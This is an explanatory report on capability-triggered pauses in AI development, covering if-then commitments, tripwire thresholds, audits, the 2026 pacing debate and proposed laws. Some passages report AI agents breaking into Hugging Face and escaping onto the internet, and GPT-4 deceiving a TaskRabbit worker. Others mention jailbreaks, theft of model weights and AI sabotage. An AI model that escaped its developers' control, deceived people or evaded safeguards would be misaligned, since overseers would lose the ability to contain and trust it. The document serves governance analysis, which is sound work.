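# AI governance with pauses triggered by capabilities: thresholds, audits, layers and international agreement

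## Background: what a capability-linked pause is and where the idea came from

A capability-linked pause is a halt in AI development that starts when a model reaches a specified ability and ends when its developer has specified safeguards in place. Suppose a company trains a model that can guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Under such a rule, the company may not release the model, or even store it, until determined users reliably fail to get that advice from it and terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. If the company can't yet meet these conditions, it must stop work on such models until it can. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, uses this example to explain the general form, an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work stops until they are.

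Capability-linked pause rules apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trigger, usually a test result, starts the pause. The pause ends when the developer meets a release condition, which specifies what it must show before work resumes. Nobody knows the length of such a pause in advance, whereas a calendar pause has fixed start and end dates.

The fuller scheme goes beyond one company's promise. It is capability-linked because the duty to act depends on what a model can do. It is anticipatory if developers or regulators write down the threshold, the safeguards and the response before any model reaches the threshold. It is testable if people outside the company can check whether the trigger has fired. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) cites British government guidance that thresholds should be ones on which several observers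 with the same information would agree. The scheme is layered if company policy, outside audit, national law and international agreement each add a check that can catch what another misses.

A policy can have some of these features and lack others. OpenAI wrote its first framework in advance and tied it to capabilities. But one of the framework's thresholds depended on whether a model gave "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Pistillo notes that observers could reasonably disagree about what that means.

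### The parts of an if-then commitment

Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea since 2023, wrote his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company, and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His weapons example consists of a capability, two safeguards, a test, and a duty to halt.

To reach the capability that Karnofsky calls a tripwire, a model must be able to advise a malicious person, interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. These details affect which models reach the tripwire. OpenAI's comparable 2023 threshold was based on someone with basic training in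 a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course. A model could help that person but still be useless to Karnofsky's novice.

A capability threshold of this sort is a proxy for risk, which is harder to measure. A risk threshold would directly limit the probability and size of the harm. Policies that use capability levels presume, as Pistillo puts it, that a model above the level poses an unacceptable risk unless protective measures are in place. This presumption can be wrong. Karnofsky points out that tight enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice, which would make the same model much less dangerous.

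Karnofsky pairs two safeguards because either alone would leave a gap. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding a pattern of dialogue that gets round the refusals. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can also undo the refusal training. So the developer needs both a model that determined users can't jailbreak and security that keeps the weights from being stolen. Publishing the weights would defeat both safeguards. Karnofsky therefore sees a case for barring open release of models above this tripwire, though he doesn't settle the question because open models also have large benefits.

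An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The ideal evaluation of whether a model helps people make weapons would give determined novices basic equipment, ordinary references and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment. Evaluators can approximate it with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread among humans but is about as hard to work with. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, see where the novices get stuck, and turn the transcripts into questions for real models. Most evaluations in 2024 were simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology.

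A model that does badly on simple tests would probably make a poor weapons adviser, but a good score doesn't show that it would make a good one. How reassuring a bad score is depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that the duty to act begins when tests suggest the tripwire is near.

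The duty to halt is what makes the policy a commitment. A developer that lacks the required safeguards may not deploy or store a model above the tripwire, which in practice probably means pausing further development once warning signs appear. Early company policies varied in how firmly they tied safeguards to capability levels. On Karnofsky's reading, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named dangerous capability levels and a range of safeguards but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply at each level.

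Someone also has to make sure the developer keeps its word. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an earlier proposal from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, lists accountability as a separate component, meaning that outsiders should be able to see whether the developer is following its policy, criticize it, and notice if the developer changes the rules in a rush.

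METR and Karnofsky both argue that people can sign the same if-then commitment whether they expect dangerous capabilities soon, late or never. Those who expect them soon expect the commitment to take effect, while the others expect it to require little more than testing. METR adds the condition that the evaluations must be accurate enough, and much of the old disagreement returns as a disagreement about the evaluations. Someone who thinks the danger is close will want sensitive tests and a wide buffer, while someone who doubts it will regard the resulting warnings as false alarms.

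Karnofsky concedes that testing will probably never rule out that a model has a tripwire capability. He also thinks the approach suits discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up over many small incidents. Another problem is that a developer that stops may fall behind one that does not. METR's answer was an escape clause that would let a company continue if others were pressing ahead dangerously and it had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The clause makes the promise easier for a competitive company to sign, but weakest when a pause would matter most.

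### How developers build and use a frontier model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make the kinds of behavior that scored well more likely. The tasks can involve many steps of writing code and using tools, and practice on them helps turn a text predictor into an agent, a system that carries out work on its own. Abilities can keep growing after training through better prompts and tools, and METR counts all of these as "scaling". Capability could therefore still rise in several ways if developers paused only pretraining.

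Deployment can be public, when customers use the model, or internal, when the developer's own staff and systems do. The difference matters because a company can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a developer that could not stop a model from helping with bioweapons would have to refrain from internal as well as public deployment.

A common measure of an AI agent's ability to work by itself is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

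Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building their own more capable successors, and it comes in degrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the range. At the mundane end, companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and to make the calculations on their chips more efficient. At the far end, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, and that successor the next one, without any human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI cannot do this yet but may be able to in the near future. Every degree of RSI could happen through internal deployment, so a rule that applied only to public release would not cover it.

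### From the 2023 pause letter to the pacing debate of 2026

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The first company policies with a conditional pause followed that autumn. On September 19, Anthropic (2023) pledged to pause scaling whenever its ability to scale outran its ability to comply with its own safety procedures. METR published the general case for such policies a week later, and OpenAI released a framework in December. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and described them as practice for later standards, audits, regulation and international enforcement.

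The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the idea from a few companies to much of the industry. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained further signatories by February 2025. The original list, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and also Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each company promised to do the following:

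- set thresholds at which it would regard severe risks as intolerable unless it had adequately mitigated them, and monitor how close its models came;
- explain how it would choose and apply safeguards to stay within those thresholds;
- set out in advance what it would do if a model met or exceeded them.

According to the UK government announcement, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below the thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025.

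This outlines a conditional pause but leaves the hardest choices open. The Seoul text let each company set its own risk thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as home governments, so it produced no common trigger. Governments took up that problem separately, and 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies mostly used capability thresholds instead. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, every policy in its August 2024 review set them for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or automating AI research.

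Karnofsky sketched a timetable that September. Voluntary commitments would multiply for one or two years, and then formal standards and outside audits would get more attention. Regulation might follow once the practices had matured, possibly in about two years. Events in 2026 made that gradual schedule harder to keep.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He is a chief executive describing his own industry, and he gives no measurement to support the claim. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during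 what The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes as an internal evaluation. One of the models involved had not yet been released, so a safeguard that took effect only at public release would have come too late. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to learn much from, but he now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

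The common term for this became "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without necessarily stopping it. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined it in terms of capability, as control over when AIs above a specified level appear within a jurisdiction. Amodei's September plan had a similar element. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a possible system of checkpoints, which is a form of if-then commitment. If a model reached a defined threshold, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

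More proposals came in late November. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) dates the first report of his proposal to November 22. On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined principles for legislation. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

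Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is a conditional pause for the developer of such a model, although Amodei still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no values for them.

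Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, replied on December 1 that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. He supports giving government the power to block dangerous models, but he thinks contested judgment calls about which models to block will be very hard to avoid given the current state of the science of risk assessment.

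## A pause set by a date compared with a pause set by a condition

Lifland's pause would start as soon as possible, while any halt under Amodei's plan would start only once a threshold was reached. The standard example of a pause set by a date is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter with 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on March 22, 2023.

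The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public, verifiable and joined by every key developer. If the labs didn't act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

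Even this pause needed some measure of capability, since someone had to decide which systems were "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) describes the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so the pause could cover runs above some amount. The institute also admitted that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The letter called for a pause of "at least" six months, which left room for an extension, but it had no test for when the pause should end.

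The pause never happened, so nobody found out whether six months would have been useful. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that companies were still rushing to build more powerful systems. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said that no new laws had passed. The institute did point to a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House.

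The institute cited the 1970s halt to recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent. On its account, scientists and government experts met at Asilomar in 1975, prohibited some experiments and wrote rules under which research could go on. That is closer to a release condition than to an end date. By September 2025 the institute was asking for a pause set by conditions. Its Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably. Neither condition comes with a test, so people could argue for years about whether it had been met.

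### The case for a condition, premise by premise

The argument for a conditional pause has five premises:

1. Nobody knows when dangerous capability will arrive.
2. Halting too early has costs.
3. Halting too late may cause harm that nobody can undo.
4. People can describe the dangerous level in advance and detect it when a model gets there.
5. Once they detect it, the halt will happen.

If the first three are true, any date is likely to be wrong, and the error will matter. A condition does better than a date only if the other two are also true.

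The premise that timing is uncertain has good empirical support. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, reviewed how close companies are to automating AI research. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. METR, using a simple forecast model, estimates that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Fist and Khan conclude that no one can tell from the data when full automation will come. Shortages of computing power or data could hold growth to its present rate, and skill at problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

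METR's measurements of time horizon show how much the uncertainty matters. METR has fitted a doubling time of 89 days to models released since 2024, and 207 days to a longer record. A horizon that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* days. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and counts a working month as 167 hours.

| | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
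|---|---|---|
| Growth in six months | 4.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Time to reach a working month | about 300 days | about 700 days |
| Horizon after 300 days | about a working month | about 44 hours |
| Horizon after 700 days | about 3,700 hours | about a working month |

Suppose a legislature wants to halt development when models can do a month's work. A pause on day 300 would come when models can do only about a week's work if growth is slow, and a pause on day 700 would come when they can do nearly two years' work if growth is fast. The value of a six-month pause also depends on the growth rate, since it would delay two doublings if growth is fast and less than one if growth is slow.

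These figures are extrapolations, and the starting value is also uncertain, because METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If the true starting value were 32 hours, models would reach a working month (167 hours) one doubling sooner, which is 89 or 207 days depending on the doubling time. A condition based on time horizon would have the same problem, because nobody could reliably tell when a model had reached 167 hours.

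Fist and Khan mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labor among the benefits that a slowdown could delay. Few people deny the empirical claim that such a delay does some harm, but how much that harm should count against a risk of catastrophe is a value judgement. Someone who gives it little weight can accept the uncertainty about timing and still conclude that developers should halt now, because halting years too early would be a tolerable mistake. Uncertainty about timing therefore favors a pause set by a condition only when combined with a view about how much delay is too much.

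Fist and Khan's main example of the harm from halting late is an engineered virus. Models can already design working viral genomes, and defenders might not be able to produce protective equipment and other safeguards before an attack. A model that escaped its developer's control might be another example. Whether either could happen is an empirical question, and experts disagree about it. How much present benefit to give up for a small reduction in the chance of an irreversible disaster is a value judgement.

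Deciding what counts as dangerous involves values, but whether tests can detect it is an empirical question. The assumption that they can is one of the two premises that later evidence weakened. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that scientists and regulators don't know how to determine a model's potential dangers reliably. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, they fear that case-by-case regulation would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Developers can also be slow to notice what a model has already done. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had got out onto the internet in July 2026.

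The other weak premise is the prediction that companies and governments will actually halt. Sanders's office quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause under dangerous conditions, and says that none of them took meaningful steps to keep its word. The office was promoting a bill at the time, and its claim is too sweeping for the months that followed. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But Anthropic chose that delay itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* reports that the company had also loosened its 2023 pledge earlier in the year. Under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so its promise depends on competitors' progress as well as on the model.

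### The attractions of a fixed date

A pause set by a date is simple because everyone knows when it begins, and nobody has to run a test or interpret the result. This is an advantage if measurement often fails. A developer also can't delay the pause by testing carelessly, which it has a reason to do when the pause depends on its own tests.

A developer can still game a pause set by a date by rushing to finish a training run before it begins, preparing data and code while it lasts, and starting a larger run as soon as it ends. Whoever enforces the pause still has to define which systems it covers, as the Future of Life Institute found. When the pause ends, work resumes whether or not anyone has made it safer. Some proposals, such as Amodei's possible 60- to 90-day wait after a model meets a trigger, combine the two kinds of rule.

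Secret training would undermine either kind of pause. Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". They added that a developer could take the lead by quietly continuing while others stopped.

### Capability that jumps past the threshold

A conditional pause works best if capability rises in small steps, because tests can then catch a model near the threshold. Progress may not be that smooth. Fist and Khan describe Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as a significant jump in AI's cybersecurity skills. They can't rule out jumps of that size every week or even every day if automated research greatly speeds up progress. At that pace, a developer would have replaced a model several times before a month-long test of it was finished.

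The usual remedy is Karnofsky's buffer, which places the warning threshold below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, and the safeguards take a year to build. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, it grows 3.4-fold in a year, so the warning should come at about 49 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows 17-fold, and the warning should come just below 10 hours. METR has estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is already past the second threshold.

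On the faster trend, someone who accepts a conditional pause and wants a full year of warning should already be asking for a halt. Their remaining disagreement with those who want to stop now would be about the growth rate, the dangerous level and how long safeguards take to build. But a wide buffer brings back the early halts that a condition was supposed to avoid. Another response is to tie the trigger to whatever would cause the jumps, such as the share of AI research done by AI, and to act before growth speeds up.

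### A permanent ban on superintelligence

Some opponents of conditional pauses argue that certain capabilities are too dangerous to permit under any safeguard. A test showing that a system could overpower its makers might come too late to help. On September 23, 2026, Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

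The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording might have outlawed a model that was only as good as people at many tasks. The September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers systems that exceed human performance "across most domains" or are capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity.

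*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a temporary pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

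So the pause would start with the law but end when a condition was met. Outsiders could easily check that condition, but it concerns the regulator's readiness and doesn't show that any model is safe. A hostile administration could extend the pause by leaving posts empty, and an impatient one could end it early by adopting weak rules.

The ban needs thresholds too, because someone must decide when a system exceeds human performance in most domains. The sponsors would also ban systems before that point if they show what the sponsors call precursor characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception item would cover very old models. OpenAI documented in 2023 that people could prompt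 GPT-4 to trick a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. The department would have to specify how much deception counts, which would mean writing ordinary capability thresholds.

The ban on superintelligence stands out because it has no release condition. Supporters think no safeguard would justify the risk. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Anyone who thinks safe superintelligence is possible will see a permanent ban as giving up enormous benefits, and may prefer the institute's 2025 statement, which would allow the prohibition to end. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the matter seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

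The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) called it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar was still promoting it on November 30. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

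### The case against stopping at all

Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is a conditional pause, but its trigger is a change of mind among the company's leaders, which nobody outside can test for.

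His claim of infeasibility is strongest for a company acting alone. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Amodei as saying in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. Both men made their support depend on coordination and some way to check it, which governments and companies could work on.

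Companies also influence what is feasible by lobbying. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic had supported by November was an industry draft that would have allowed the government to block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent.

President Trump's objection is broader. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If that is right, any pause gives rivals a chance to win, and the fear of losing to China is a reason to reject every trigger. This reasoning holds only if the winner can control what it has built. The Future of Life Institute disputed that in 2023, writing that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. A pause could therefore be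 a mistake early in the race but sensible near the end, depending on how well developers can control their models by then.

Fist and Khan suggest that people who haven't made up their minds support cheap preparatory steps by the government now, so that slowing down is possible if automated research turns out to be seriously risky. They favor steps that would do little harm if the danger proves overblown. Clark and Favaro likewise ask for the "option" to slow or pause. These proposals need less agreement than an immediate halt does, but there is a danger that governments will prepare instead of deciding whether to slow or pause.

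### Whether a pause stores up hardware for a later jump

A pause in training doesn't by itself stop anyone from making chips or building data centers. According to the hardware overhang argument, a pause may therefore lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, because developers can use all the new hardware at once, along with whatever they have learned in the meantime about using it efficiently. The public would then get one much better model, with little time to adapt, instead of a series of slightly better ones.

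In the worst case, developers would make up all the lost growth on the first day after the pause. On the faster METR trend, a six-month pause that began with a horizon of 16 hours would then end with a jump to about 66 hours. The pause would still have allowed six months of work on safeguards, but regulators would have lost the chance to learn from the models in between. If no growth builds up during the pause, the horizon starts growing again from 16 hours.

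The real effect is probably somewhere between those cases. Developers learn by building and using models, and stockpiled chips can't replace all of that experience. A pause could also make investors less willing to pay for new data centers. But if a shortage of computing power is what limits AI research, as Fist and Khan think possible, stockpiled chips would relieve it. No coordinated pause has taken place, so nobody has measured the effect.

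Both kinds of pause are open to this objection, though perhaps not equally. If companies know the end date, they can plan to have their equipment ready by then. If the end depends on a condition, stockpiling is a riskier investment, but the pause may last longer and leave more time for hardware to accumulate.

One answer is to pause the hardware build-up too. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), to stop construction of new data centers until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, also opposes them. Such a moratorium would slow the build-up at home, but developers could keep training in existing centers, and companies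 could build abroad. It would also limit computing power for uses unrelated to frontier training.

A narrower answer is to control the restart. The rules could cap the first training run after the pause at slightly more computation than the last run before it, and allow a larger one only after developers had tested the resulting model. Developers would then have to bring the stored hardware into use gradually, but the authorities would need a way to check how much computation each run used.

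## Thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare the capability thresholds that can start a conditional pause with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model can add to the chance that cybercriminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger would describe what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, but not how many criminals there are or how much they could destroy.

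Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries also have a middle band, in which operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

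Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better founded because they limit what society cares about. Risk thresholds also make dangers comparable. A regulator could allow the same expected number of deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons, whereas a company that picks a capability level for each may unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one than from the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk its finished model poses is acceptable.

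But nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them. A company that must keep its estimate below a certain number also has an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much one values a human life or the benefits of a new technology.

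### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, Koessler and colleagues would first set the acceptable risk, then map how a model's capabilities could cause harm, and then look for the capability level at which the risk exceeds the limit. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. In the scenario, an attacker with a college education but no laboratory experience tries to make and release a known pathogen. One such person makes a serious attempt every ten years, and one successful release in ten becomes a catastrophe. The attacker has a 20 percent chance of completing every step except producing the pathogen. Production is the bottleneck because it takes practical skill, and a novice without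 help manages it only 1 percent of the time. The overall chance of success without help is therefore 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 percent.

A model could remove the bottleneck by acting as a coach that looks at the novice's failed attempts and explains what went wrong. If coaching raised the success rate at that step to 50 percent, the overall chance would rise to 10 percent. The added risk per year is the number of attempts, times the increase in the chance of success, times the chance that a release becomes a catastrophe:

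0.1 × (0.10 − 0.002) × 0.1 ≈ 0.00098

This is almost exactly the regulator's limit, so the capability threshold is the ability to coach novices to a 50 percent success rate at the hardest step. A controlled trial with a harmless substitute task, as Karnofsky suggests, would show whether half the novices finish with the model's help and whether the 1 percent figure is right.

The result depends heavily on the number of attackers. If ten people a year tried, the same model would exceed the limit about a hundredfold, and the threshold would have to fall from 50 percent to 1.5 percent. Evaluators would need thousands of volunteers to tell 1.5 percent from 1 percent. Testing the model can't show how many people want to carry out an attack, so a company that sets its threshold without help from a government has to guess that number, even though it is one of the most important in the calculation.

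### Criteria for choosing a tripwire

Developers can't prepare expensive safeguards for every imaginable misuse. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes five criteria for abilities that deserve a tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how a widely available model with the ability would endanger society.
- Keeping the risk low could require safeguards that are hard to build. If a cheap fix exists, developers can simply apply it.
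- Without those safeguards, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that evaluators could in principle run within a year or so.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion excludes fraud, for example. A model might be very good at fraud, but early incidents would probably lead banks to improve their detection before losses became catastrophic.

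Limit evals are harder tests for models that already pass the easy ones. Evaluators can't work out what test to build from a vague threshold, such as Google DeepMind's from 2024, which concerned a model "capable of significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". A model that passes a limit eval could still be harmless in practice, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

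Biological weapons meet the criteria most easily. COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars in lost output, and developers don't know how to make a model reliably resist jailbreaks. Besides the tripwire for novices, Karnofsky proposes one for a model that would let several moderately resourced state programs match what a well-resourced team of top experts could do in 2023. His precedent for testing this is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory challenged physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. The least certain part of the case for the novice tripwire is the assumption that remote advice is enough. In 2024, researchers were still testing whether even a human expert could guide a novice remotely.

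The case for a cyberattack threshold is weaker, as Karnofsky acknowledges. He suggests one tripwire for a model that raises a moderately resourced state's hacking to the level of the top intelligence services, and another for a model that dramatically speeds up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage, which only just reaches the lower of his two figures, and many years have no comparable attack. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws. However, there is no longer much doubt about timing, because in August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber level in its framework.

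The harm from automated AI research is indirect. Karnofsky's tripwire is a model that could do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or that by any mechanism made AI progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024. Such teams had at most a few hundred people each. A model that could replace them might amount to hundreds of thousands of extra researchers, and the resulting progress could carry models past the other tripwires before anyone had safeguards ready. Karnofsky calls the gravest of these risks "speculative and highly debatable", but he argues that the tripwire is useful even without them, because skill at AI research would be an early sign of skill at research in fields such as robotics.

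This ability is also hard to test, because real research projects can take months. Developers could instead watch for acceleration in the overall pace of progress, but they would then notice the danger only after it had begun.

OpenAI uses stricter criteria. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Thezvi objects that the framework therefore covers only specific, named dangers that someone can measure. Karnofsky, for example, includes persuasion even though he can't put a figure on the harm of a manipulated election, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves it to other measures, such as restrictions on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning. Requiring measurability makes triggers easier to check, but a serious danger that nobody can measure yet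 won't set one off.

### The thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and others for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research. OpenAI applies two general levels, High and Critical, to each danger it tracks. These levels date from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) wrote in May "remains the foundation" of its approach.

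| Developer and domain | Level | Required response | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons | Maintain or improve existing protections against jailbreaks and theft | No firm commitment |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Lets a well-resourced team do what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | No firm commitment |
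| Anthropic: sabotage by AI systems | Has enough access and ability that sabotage raising the odds of a later catastrophe is plausible | Report on abilities, behavior, monitoring and overall risk | No firm commitment |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Stronger security, monitoring of internal development, alignment tests and outside review | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
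| OpenAI: High, in tracked domains | Could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Sufficiently reduce the risks before deployment | Deployment waits |
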